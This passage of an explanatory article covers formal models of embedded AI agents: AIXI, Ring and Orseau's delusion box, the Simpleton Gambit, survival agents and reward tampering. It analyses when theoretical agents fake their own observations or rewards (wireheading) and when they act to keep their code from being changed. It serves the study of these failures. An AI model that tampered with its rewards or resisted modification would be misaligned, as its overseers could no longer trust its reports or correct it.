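# Space-time embedded intelligence: formal models of agents computed by their environment

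## The standard agent model and the assumptions it makes

Space-time embedded intelligence is a formal definition of intelligence for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The world stores the agent's program, can alter it at any moment, and carries out the computation that turns it into behaviour. Laurent Orseau, then at AgroParisTech, and Mark Ring, of the Swiss research institute IDSIA, published the definition in 2012 in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. It belongs to universal artificial intelligence, a field that studies what an agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan would do, and uses this as a standard for real agents. The theory had previously placed the agent outside the world, with its own computer and memory. Orseau and Ring reached their definition by removing these protections a few at a time. Each protection can be found in the equations of the older model.

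### Actions, observations, histories

At each step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation, but actions and observations can be any symbols.

The history $ao_{1:t}$ is the sequence of actions and observations through step $t$, and $ao_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps the history to the next action or to a probability distribution over actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. In the simplest case, it is a deterministic program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations. A noisy environment is instead a probability distribution over observations or, equivalently, a weighted mixture of deterministic programs.

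Two further functions define how well an agent performs. A utility function $u$ gives every history a value between 0 and 1. A horizon function $\gamma$ gives each time step a weight $\gamma_t$. The weights must have a finite sum, because otherwise two policies could both accumulate infinite utility and there would be no way to tell which was better. In reinforcement learning, the utility is the reward $r_t$, which the agent reads from its latest observation. In chess, for example, the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 at all other times.

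### A prior, and how the agent updates it

The agent does not know which program it faces. It starts with a prior: a weight $w_q$ for each candidate program, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. After each step it discards every program whose output differs from what it has observed. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), write the total weight still standing as

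$$\rho(o_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}) := \sum_{q\ \text{consistent with}\ ao_{1:t}} w_q .$$

The probability of the next observation is the total weight of the surviving programs that predict it, divided by the total weight of all the surviving programs.

Suppose there are only three candidate programs. "Zero" always prints 0, "echo" prints the agent's current action, and "blink" prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Let their lengths be 2, 3 and 3 bits (real programs are longer) and give a program of length $n$ the weight $2^{-n}$, so that the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. At step 1 the agent plays 0 and sees 0. All three programs predicted this, so their weights stay the same. At step 2 the agent plays 1. Echo and blink now predict a 1 and zero predicts a 0, so the probability of seeing a 1 is (1/8 + 1/8) ÷ 1/2, or one half. The agent sees a 1, which rules out zero and leaves echo and blink equally likely,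 with weight 1/8 each. If the agent plays 1 at step 3, echo and blink predict different outputs, so the result will rule one of them out. If it plays 0, both predict 0 and the agent learns nothing about which is right.

A universal prior does the same with every computable environment at once, and gives simpler ones more weight. Simplicity is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal Turing machine (a machine able to run any program) output the object $x$. No algorithm can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Hutter noted in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that changing the universal machine shifts $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. An environment $\mu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so one whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's gets 1,024 times as much weight. A closely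 related prior, written $\xi$ in the literature, instead adds up $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over all programs $q$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent that combines this prior with exhaustive planning. In words: keep every program that reproduces the whole history so far, weight each by its length, work out the average total reward that would follow from each possible action if every later action were also the best available, and take the action with the highest average. With a lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter's formula for the action at step $k$ is

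$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine. The sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the agent's best action. They alternate because the agent sees each observation before choosing its next action.

Orseau and Ring work with a more general form, in which $u$ replaces the reward and $\gamma$ replaces the fixed lifetime. The value of playing $a_t$ after the history $ao_{<t}$ is

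$$V(ao_{<t},a_t) := \sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid ao_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\,u(ao_{1:t})+\max_{a_{t+1}}V(ao_{1:t},a_{t+1})\Big],$$

and the agent plays whichever action has the highest value. Setting $u=r_t$ gives back a reinforcement learner. A goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 once, when it reaches its goal. A prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time the observation it thought most probable turns up. A knowledge-seeking agent has $u=-\rho(o_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$, so its utility rises as candidate programs drop out, and at step 3 of the example it would play 1. (Strictly, $-\rho$ lies between −1 and 0. Adding 1 to it repairs that and changes no decision.)

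AIXI is more a definition than an algorithm. Hutter describes it as only limit-computable, which means that a program could print guesses at the right action that eventually stop changing, but without any indication of when they have stopped.

### Two ways to score an agent

The same ingredients, rearranged, give a score for any agent whatever. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Shane Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is a weighted sum:

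$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

$E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward stays bounded, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. There is no separate horizon function, so any discounting of later rewards is left to the environments. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows Legg and Hutter in this, and treats the score as the prototype of a family of scores with other possible weights.

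The three toy programs show the sum at work. Let an observation of 1 at step $t$ carry a reward of $2^{-t}$. The policy "always play 1" earns nothing from zero, a total of 1 from echo and 1/3 from blink, so its score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/3, or 1/6. "Always play 0" earns only the 1/3 from blink and scores 1/24. No policy can beat 1/6 here, since echo is the only one of the three that responds to actions. In the full setting the top score belongs to AIXI, provided, as Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out, that AIXI and the score use the same universal machine. (Critics have made a good deal of that dependence on the machine.)

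*Universal Intelligence* places no limits on the agent's internal workings, so an agent that needs a billion years to choose each action scores as well as one that makes the same choices in a millisecond. Orseau and Ring observe that an actual agent built to maximise the score would compute forever and never act.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had dealt with that difficulty in 1995, before AIXI existed, with a notion they called bounded optimality. In Orseau and Ring's restatement, one starts from a particular machine $M$, which determines a set $\Pi^M$ of programs that can run on it within its limits of time and memory. At each interaction step the machine runs the agent's program for a fixed slice of time, 0.01 seconds for instance, picking up the computation where the last slice ended. If the program has no action ready, a default action goes out in its place. The bounded-optimal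 agent is the program with the best average result:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M}\sum_{q\in Q}p(q)\,u(h(\pi,q)),$$

where $Q$ is a set of environments, $p(q)$ is the probability of each, and $h(\pi,q)$ is the history that $\pi$ and $q$ produce together. The maximum here runs over whole programs. AIXI's runs over actions. A bounded-optimal chess program may therefore play many moves that are not the best on the board, so long as no other program for the same machine would do better overall; a program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out gets no credit for it.

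### What the dualist framework takes for granted

Orseau and Ring compare the standard agent model to dualism in the philosophy of mind, the view that mind and matter are separate. In the model, the agent computes separately from its environment, and the two exchange only actions and observations. Several assumptions follow from this separation, and most of them appear in Hutter's formula.

The standard model treats the agent as immortal, with code that nobody reads or changes. The later maxima in the formula, up to $\max_{a_m}$, stand for choices the agent has yet to make, and the calculation assumes that the same maximising rule will make them. No environment in the sum can inspect, replace or switch off that rule.

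The standard model assumes that the agent's memory is reliable. Hutter credits AIXI with a perfect memory of every interaction. The innermost sum in AIXI's definition keeps only programs that reproduce the entire history, which makes sense only if the stored history is true. A single forged entry could make the agent permanently discard the true environment as inconsistent with its history.

The standard model assumes that the agent's computation happens outside the environment. The candidate programs $q$ compute only observations. Evaluating the agent's formula uses none of the environment's time, energy or matter, and the answer is always ready before the next step, however much work it takes. Bounded optimality limits the agent's time and memory, but $M$ is still outside every environment in $Q$, so none of them can damage it.

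The mathematics allows environments in which the agent can tamper with its own observations. Such an environment is one of the programs in AIXI's sum, and AIXI would learn about it like any other. People add the assumption that inputs are reliable when they use the model and take a high reward to mean that the agent has done what its designers wanted.

AIXI is an uncomputable idealisation, but the essay *The Problem with AIXI* argues that a practical version would have the same problems, and this seems right. AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on time and program length, would be a physical object once somebody built it. The world could affect it by routes other than its sensors, and its formula would not include those routes.

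### Why Orseau and Ring removed the assumptions

In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that the usual framework is very useful in practice because it avoids a number of real-life complications, but that he and Ring wanted to face them. An intelligent program on a computer will be part of the world, and the world will compute it. He said that people who work with robots know this well, and called the project an obvious thing to do that nobody, to his knowledge, had done from this angle.

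Orseau acknowledged that an agent in the traditional dualist framework can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its body, if "body" means sensors and limbs, because those already belong to the environment. But the agent cannot represent damage to the part of itself that does the predicting. He considered the framework quite safe as long as one can treat the skull and brain as unbreakable, ageless and immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. If any of those conditions fails, the agent may compute differently from the way it assumes it will, and so choose differently. He thought this mattered more for software than for people, since source code is easier to tamper with than a brain, and he expected advanced systems to face an enormous number of attempts to crack and modify them. He thought it was probably not very relevant to applied machine learning.

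The work appeared in two pairs of companion papers. In 2011, Orseau and Ring, in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let the agent rewrite its own code while the environment could only read it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, from the same year, first gave the agent control over its inputs and then gave the environment write access to the code as well. Of the 2012 papers, *Memory Issues* exposes the memory and leaves the code alone, while *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* exposes both and finally takes away the outside computer. That makes six models, with AIXI as the baseline:

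| Model | Paper | Can the inputs be changed? | Can the code be changed? | Can the memory be changed? | What computes the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (AIXI) | Hutter | No special provision | No | No | An outside machine |
| Self-modifying agent with readable code | Orseau and Ring, 2011 | No special provision | Yes, by the agent; the environment can only read it | No | An outside machine |
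| Agent with a delusion box | Ring and Orseau, 2011 | Yes, by the agent | No | No | An outside machine |
| Fully modifiable agent | Ring and Orseau, 2011 | Yes, by the agent | Yes, by the agent and the environment | No | An outside machine |
| Agent with modifiable memory | Orseau and Ring, 2012 (*Memory Issues*) | Inputs arrive as memory contents | No | Yes, by the environment | An outside machine |
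| Space-embedded agent | Orseau and Ring, 2012 (*Space-Time*) | No separate input channel | Yes, by the agent and the environment | Yes, by the agent and the environment | An outside machine |
| Space-time-embedded agent | Orseau and Ring, 2012 (*Space-Time*) | No separate input channel | Yes, by the environment, which also runs the agent | Yes, by the environment, which also runs the agent | The environment |

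The lower entries in the inputs column are not a plain yes or no because those models do not separate inputs from the agent's own state. In the memory model, the environment outputs the agent's entire next memory at each step, so an observation and a memory state are the same object. In the two embedded models, the environment writes directly into the bits that make up the agent, so anything the agent perceives is part of the agent itself.

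## Agents that can rewrite their own inputs: the delusion box

The standard model allows environments in which an agent can tamper with its own observations, but does not treat them as a special case. Ring and Orseau thought they deserved special attention because a machine in the real world has considerable control over whatever is physically close to it, especially its own sensors. They thought an intelligent agent would probably, in time, find a short circuit that gave it high utility in a way its designers never intended. So they built such a short circuit into the environment and worked out what four kinds of agent would do with it.

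### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, and at each step it outputs an observation $o^e_t$. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. It applies a function $d_t$ to that output and passes the result to the agent:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t), \qquad a_t=\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle .$$

The agent supplies the box's function through its actions. Each action consists of a program $d_t$ for the box to run and an ordinary action $a^e_t$ for the inner environment. The box initially runs the identity function, which changes nothing. Suppose the inner environment outputs a room temperature of 12 degrees. The agent reads 12 under the identity function. If its action contains the program "print 21", the agent reads 21 while the room stays at 12.

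Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to $d_t$, both for simplicity and to emphasise how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. The agent does not know at the outset that its actions have two components, or that there is a box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored, and that its probability for the presence of a box, $P(DB)$, is now high enough for their arguments to hold. This is quite a large assumption, because AIXI does not always explore enough to find the best course of action, and an agent that never discovers the box will never use it on purpose.

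### Four agents

All four agents plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility and horizon functions. Ring and Orseau write the horizon function as $w(t,k)$, the weight that an agent at step $t$ puts on a future step $k$.

| Agent | Utility of the history $h$ | Horizon function |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in the latest observation, between 0 and 1 | 1 while $k-t\le m$, then 0 |
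| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$ |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the latest observation was the one $\rho$ made most probable, otherwise 0 | 1 while $k-t\le m$, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 when $k-t=m$, otherwise 0 |

The goal-seeker's goal is a function of the observations alone. Its weights halve at every step, so it does better to reach its goal early. The knowledge-seeker's utility depends only on how much it will have learned $m$ steps from now, where $m$ is a constant, so it is not penalized for a slow start.

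Each agent also has a twin that plans with knowledge of the true environment. Ring and Orseau use the twins as a standard, because a learning agent that takes the same actions as its twin behaves optimally.

The paper presents its four results on the delusion box as "statements" backed by "arguments", which it describes as less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Statements 1 and 2 come with short inequalities that a reader can check line by line, while the arguments for Statements 3 and 4 are looser.

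### Reward, goals and predictions

According to Statement 1, the reward-maximising agent will use the box. The reward arrives as part of the observation, so the agent only has to send a program that overwrites the reward with a 1.

To see when it will do this, let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that the agent expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box earns 1 per step if the box exists, so the value of using it is more than $P(DB)$. For the value of not using it, Ring and Orseau make the most generous assumption they can: the agent gets $\bar r$ if there is a box and a perfect 1 if there is none. The agent must therefore use the box by the time that

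$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + \big(1-P(DB)\big), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest behaviour earns no reward ($\bar r=0$), the bound is 0.5. The bound increases with the reward for honest behaviour, to 0.67 at $\bar r=0.5$ and 0.91 at $\bar r=0.9$, and reaches 1 only if that reward is maximal at every step.

These figures are upper bounds, and the agent may well switch at a lower probability. They assume that the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box, which is hard to believe if honest behaviour earns it only 0.5 in a world with one. If honest behaviour earns $\bar r$ in both worlds, the agent switches once $P(DB)$ exceeds $\bar r$. For $\bar r=0.5$, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.5, and for $\bar r=0$ any positive probability is enough.

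Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that a Gödel machine would also use the box. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The proof requirement doesn't stop it from using the box, because doing so is an improvement according to its own utility function.

Statement 2 makes the same claim about the goal-seeking agent. Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest run of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of actions the agent would need to reach the goal in the inner environment. The halving weights make a goal $n$ steps away worth $2^{-n}$. If the agent programs the box to print the winning observations, the value is more than $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$. If it does the real work, the value is at most $2^{-l}$, with or without a box. It therefore uses the box no later than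 when

$$P(DB) > 2^{|o^+|-l}.$$

For a goal that three observations would satisfy but that takes ten actions to reach honestly, faking it is worth 1/8 if the box exists, and achieving it is worth 1/1,024. The bound is therefore $2^{-7}$, or 1/128, so a probability of less than 1% that the box exists is enough to make faking the better choice. The reward-maximising agent's bound never falls below one half. Much of the difference comes from the steep horizon function, under which saving seven steps multiplies the payoff by 128. If the honest route took only four steps, the goal-seeker's bound would also be one half.

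For the prediction-seeking agent (Statement 3), Ring and Orseau count errors. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so a predictor in environment $q$ makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors. The set of all environments that contain a box weighs more than the true environment, which is only one of its members. If the set has weight $2^{-10}$ and the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$, the agent needs about 10 errors to become confident that there is a box, but about 100 to identify the true environment. Once more than half of the remaining weight belongs to environments with a box, the agent programs the box to print something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, in place of the real observations, which might have caused further errors. This argument is more of a sketch than the ones for reward and goals, because Ring and Orseau do not calculate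 the value of the two courses of action here.

They invite a comparison with human drug use, but find that it fits the reward-maximising agent badly. That agent overwrites only its reward. It can still reason, and it still receives the rest of its information about the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, and so go blind, which Ring and Orseau thought was closer to the human case. (All of these agents can use the box safely, because nothing in this model can damage their code. Without that protection, the reward-maximising agent comes to behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive.)

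### Why the knowledge-seeker looks at the world

According to Statement 4, the knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box, because observations it generates itself don't rule out any candidate programs.

Suppose eight environments remain, each with a delusion box, a different inner world and a weight of 1/64. Their total weight is 1/8. If the agent programs the box to print ones, all eight environments output ones, and $\rho(h)$ stays at 1/8 while this continues. If the agent leaves its observations unaltered, it can find actions to which the eight inner worlds respond differently, and $\rho(h)$ can fall as far as 1/64, the weight of the true environment alone. In general, a program sent to the box cannot reduce $\rho(h)$ below the total weight of the environments that have a box, so the agent needs real information from the inner world to reduce it further.

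The word "consistently" allows for occasional use of the box. A box program that loses no information, such as one that swaps all the zeros and ones, would not harm the agent anyway.

A more serious limit is that Statement 4 covers only the twin, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment while $\rho$ still measures its utility. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Orseau filled much of this gap in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He presented the knowledge-seeker as a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher to give it rewards, and proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the value of its behaviour converges to the best possible value.

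In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained informally that an agent can fake a reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would plant in its own observations. He suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. He also warned against confusing knowledge-seeking with the aim of predicting every possible future. An agent with that aim could jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, because it could then predict perfectly. He said a knowledge-seeker gives such a move no value.

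### Noise that passes for knowledge

In the same interview, Orseau admitted that the 2011 agent works properly only in deterministic environments. In a noisy environment, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. He accepted "self-delusion" as a fair description of this behavior, which can occur without a delusion box.

Suppose an agent can watch a television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns of static at every step, or open a cupboard that is equally likely to be full or empty. Opening the cupboard halves $\rho(h)$ once, while each step of watching television divides it by 1,024, so an agent with utility $-\rho(h)$ watches television. If one thinks of the noisy world as a mixture of deterministic programs, each with its own built-in list of patterns, the agent isn't making a mistake, because each new pattern rules out most of the programs,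 even though nobody would want to tell them apart.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, show where the confusion enters. Write the agent's probability for its next observation as a mixture over candidate environments $\nu$, which may now be noisy:

$$\xi(o)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(o).$$

The weight $w_\nu$ expresses the agent's uncertainty about which environment is the true one, and the factor $\nu(o)$ expresses the noise inside environment $\nu$. An observation can be improbable for either reason. The 2011 utility, $-\xi$ in this notation, and a variant with utility $-\log\xi$ both depend only on the product of the weight and the factor.

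Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the agent by changing what counts as utility. Their version, KL-KSA, scores an observation by how much it changes the agent's weights. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) In the notation of Aslanides and his co-authors, the utility is the information gain

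$$u = \mathrm{Ent}(w\ \text{before}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w\ \text{after}),\qquad \mathrm{Ent}(w)=-\sum_\nu w_\nu\log_2 w_\nu .$$

In the example, every candidate environment gives each pattern of static the same probability, 1/1,024. Seeing a pattern therefore doesn't change the weights, and the gain is zero. Opening the cupboard removes the agent's one bit of uncertainty, a gain of 1, so the repaired agent opens it.

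Orseau and colleagues showed that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. They also showed that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which a reward-maximising agent with the same prior does not generally do. The definition works for any countable class of noisy environments and any prior over it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when all the environments are deterministic, the information gain coincides with the $-\log\xi$ version, since every surprise then comes from uncertainty.

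Programs that halt, like noise, can mislead a knowledge-seeking agent. A program may halt and output nothing more, so the probabilities of all the next observations can add up to less than 1. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two equally likely environments. Action α makes one of them print 0 and the other print 1, each with probability 0.1. Action β makes both print 0 with probability 0.5. Otherwise, under either action, the world ends. Only α lets the agent tell the two environments apart. Yet the $-\log\xi$ agent values α at 0.432 bits and β at 0.5, so it picks β and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this, because α is then worth one bit and β zero.

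Aslanides and his co-authors also ran the three knowledge-seekers in simulated 10-by-10 mazes with a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. The agents planned six steps ahead by random sampling, and the score was the share of the maze they explored, averaged over 50 runs. When the agents had to learn only the dispenser's location, the $-\xi$ and $-\log\xi$ agents found the dispenser and stayed there, since its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. KL-KSA had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more of the maze. When the maze's layout was also unknown, KL-KSA explored much more than the other two. In one run it ignored the dispenser and had seen more than 90% of the maze by step 440. The agents were short-sighted approximations with very small sets of hypotheses, so the results illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about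 agents with a universal prior. The mazes also contained no delusion box.

### Utility computed on a model of the world

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. But people want machines to do things other than explore, and adding rewards would bring the problem back. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that alternates between seeking information and maximising reward. Statement 1 would still apply to it during the reward phases.

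Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argued for a different solution. "Wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let a rat press a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. Hibbard considered the delusion box an exact analogue of this for reinforcement learners. The analogy is looser for other agents, which have no reward signal, but he thought the box was a natural way to extend the idea to them.

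He proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world. The agent uses its history to infer what the environment is like, then assigns utility to the states of that inferred environment. Suppose the agent's task is to warm the room from 12 degrees to 21. An agent whose utility depends on the thermometer reading only needs to send the program "print 21". An agent with a model-based utility function predicts that the program will change the reading but leave the room cold, so it gains nothing by sending it. Hibbard had presented examples of such agents that do not choose to delude themselves in a 2012 paper.

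In the 2013 note, Hibbard used two everyday examples. The first is his own reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him. He values them now, so he counts that outcome as bad. The second example answers the objection that a model-based utility function requires an accurate model, which an agent might not have. Hibbard replied that an agent with an inaccurate model would run into much simpler trouble than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

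That reply is fair, but a delusion box makes it harder for the agent to keep an accurate model. An agent that doesn't know about the box has no reason to discount what comes out of it, and one that does know can discount the observations it fabricated only if its record of past actions, including the programs it sent, is correct. The designers also have to find "the temperature of the room" inside a model that the agent built. The addiction example works only because Hibbard judges the future by his present motives, since he might approve of the same outcome if he judged it by the motives he would have as an addict.

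### Reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked when a reinforcement learning agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that interfering with the reward process would help it maximise its objective. They used causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from an agent's decisions to the things they affect, and from those to its utility. These diagrams show whether a decision could raise utility by affecting the reward process itself.

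An agent can tamper with its reward in two ways. In reward function tampering, it changes the rule that turns events into rewards. For example, a cleaning robot with a camera could rewrite the part of its software that awards points for clean rooms. In RF-input tampering (RF stands for "reward function"), the agent leaves the rule unchanged but corrupts the information that goes into it. The robot could do this by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens.

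Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box to feed false observations to its goal function, which never changes. Their reward-maximising agent doesn't fit neatly under either changing the function or falsifying its inputs, because in the 2011 model the environment supplies the reward as a finished number. The box overwrites that number without altering anything that produced it.

Everitt and his co-authors describe design principles against each kind of tampering, and report that combining them keeps both kinds from becoming instrumental goals. Statement 1 concerns an agent whose utility is whatever number reaches it, so it gives no reason to think that every agent trained on rewards must end up using the delusion box. To avoid the box, Ring and Orseau replaced reward with knowledge, whereas Everitt and colleagues keep the reward and change how the agent uses it. Such a design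 removes a motive for tampering but not the means, and an agent could still corrupt its reward process by accident.

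## Agents whose code the environment can read or change

Nothing in the delusion box model can harm the agent's program. Orseau and Ring had already exposed the program a little in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, where the agent can rewrite its code and the environment can read it.

An environment that can read an agent's code can respond to the code as well as to the agent's actions. A standard environment receives only the agent's actions, so it can't distinguish a capable planner that has a reason to output 0 at every step from a one-line program that can only output 0. An environment with read access can distinguish them, so it can reward an agent for having a particular program.

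### The Simpleton Gambit

In the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent extremely high utility, more than it could get any other way, if the agent turns itself into a trivial program that can only take one default action. Orseau and Ring used this offer to ask whether their four agents would modify themselves to their own detriment.

According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximises utility agrees to become a simpleton if doing so leads to the highest utility available. It agrees even though the simpleton won't be intelligent enough to appreciate the outcome, because it adds up the utilities of future histories before the change, and that sum has no term for how intelligent it will be afterwards.

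One can work out from the four utility functions whether an environment can make such an offer to every kind of agent, at least when the agent knows the offer is genuine. The reward-maximising agent accepts a promise of reward 1 at every step. The goal-seeking agent accepts if the environment will produce the winning observations sooner than the agent could obtain them itself. It has nothing to lose afterwards, since it can reach its goal only once. The prediction-seeking agent accepts an endless sequence of zeros if its utility still counts the predictions of $\rho$ after the change.

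The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a constant stream of zeros. Because a simpleton cannot experiment, the agent would agree to become one only if the environment sent it more information than it could gather through its own experiments. This makes it the hardest of the four agents to persuade, although its utility function alone doesn't rule out agreeing.

An agent that is unsure whether the offer is genuine has to weigh the risk of fraud. Suppose it earns an average reward of 0.6 per step on its own, and the gambit pays 1 per step if genuine and 0 if not. It accepts if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. If it is wrong, it gets a very low payoff because, as noted on LessWrong, it can no longer act to improve matters, as it could after an ordinary bad bet.

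Ring and Orseau call agents mortal if their code can change so that they no longer optimise their utility function. The interaction continues after this kind of death, but the new code produces different actions from those the old code would have produced.

### A program that predicts its own replacement

The delusion paper then lets the environment write to the code as well. The code now sits inside the inner environment, but an outside machine of unlimited speed still executes it. Each action $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t,c'_t\rangle$ now includes the code $c'_t$ that the agent proposes to run next, along with the box program $d_t$ and the ordinary action $a^e_t$. The environment returns $o_t=\langle o''_t,c_t\rangle$, where $o''_t$ is an ordinary observation and $c_t$ is the code that will actually run next, which may differ from the code the agent proposed.

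The agent's initial code $c_0$ is a piece of text, and Ring and Orseau define it as

$$c_0(h) := \text{``}\arg\max_{a} v_t(h,a)\text{''},$$

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big],\qquad h'=hao,$$

where the second line is part of the text too, and $t$ is the step at which the agent is making its decision. The formula is almost the same as the standard agent's. The change is in the last term, where the standard formula assumes that the agent will take the best available action at the next step. This one uses $c(h')$, the action that the returned code $c$ would choose after the history $h'$. If the environment returns $c_0$ unaltered, then $c(h')$ is again the best action, and the definition refers to itself. If the environment returns a different program, the calculation follows that program's choices, however bad they are.

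Suppose an agent has a risky action that earns 1 now but gives the environment a 10% chance to overwrite its code with a simpleton. A safe action earns 0 now and leaves the code unchanged. Each of the next 20 steps earns 1 if the original code is running and 0 if the simpleton is. A planner that assumes its original code will always be running values the risky action at 21 and the safe one at 20, so it chooses the risky action. The modifiable agent accounts for the possible overwrite, so it values the risky action at 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 and chooses the safe one.

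The formula still takes the full history $h$ as input and assumes that it is correct. In this model, the environment can destroy the program but cannot falsify the program's record of the past.

### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau add a fifth agent whose only aim is to keep its code. Its utility is

$$u_t = 1 \iff c_t=c_0,\qquad\text{and otherwise } u_t=0,$$

with the same horizon function as the reward-maximising agent, so it tries to preserve its original program for the next $m$ steps. The test is strict. A rewrite that made the program run twice as fast without changing a single decision would count as death.

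A survival agent benefits from understanding its surroundings, because it can then plan to avoid danger, so it has some reason to explore. But Statement 5 holds that in some environments it will stop. The argument uses an environment $q_A$ with two actions. Action 1 leaves the code alone. Action 0 deletes the code for one step, after which the environment restores it:

$$o_t=\begin{cases}\langle 0,0\rangle & \text{if } a^e_t=0 \text{ and } c_{t-1}=c_0,\\ \langle 0,c_0\rangle & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

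The deletion works as a negative reward. Once $q_A$ seems probable enough, the agent never tries action 0 again.

A rough bound shows how soon this happens. Let $N$ be the number of steps the agent cares about and $\varepsilon$ the probability it gives to all environments other than $q_A$. If it plays 1 forever, it gets at least $(1-\varepsilon)N$. If it tries action 0 once more, it gets at most $(1-\varepsilon)(N-1)+\varepsilon N$. So trying again is worse whenever $\varepsilon<1/(N+1)$, which is 1% for $N=99$. The true environment might stop behaving like $q_A$ after the agent's last use of action 0, and the agent would never find out, even if action 0 had become the only protection against some later danger.

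Orseau had used the same kind of proof to show that AIXI can stop exploring, so the weakness isn't peculiar to mortal agents.

### When a reward agent becomes a survival agent

According to Statement 6, the central result of the delusion paper, in a special case the optimal reward-maximising agent with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent.

In this special case, the agent's code can be only its original code or a simpleton that always plays 0, makes the box output 0 and proposes itself as the next code. If the original code is running, an optimal agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, as in Statement 1. If the simpleton is running, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps where the code is intact. The two agents also have the same horizon function, so they rank every course of action in the same way.

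Through a small slip in timing, the survival agent's definition tests $c_t$, the code that comes back at step $t$, while the argument for Statement 6 tests $c_{t-1}$, the code that chose the action at step $t$. If the definition is taken literally, the reward agent is equivalent to a survival agent whose horizon is one step shorter. This could matter only for threats at the very end of the horizon.

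The argument depends much more on its special conditions:

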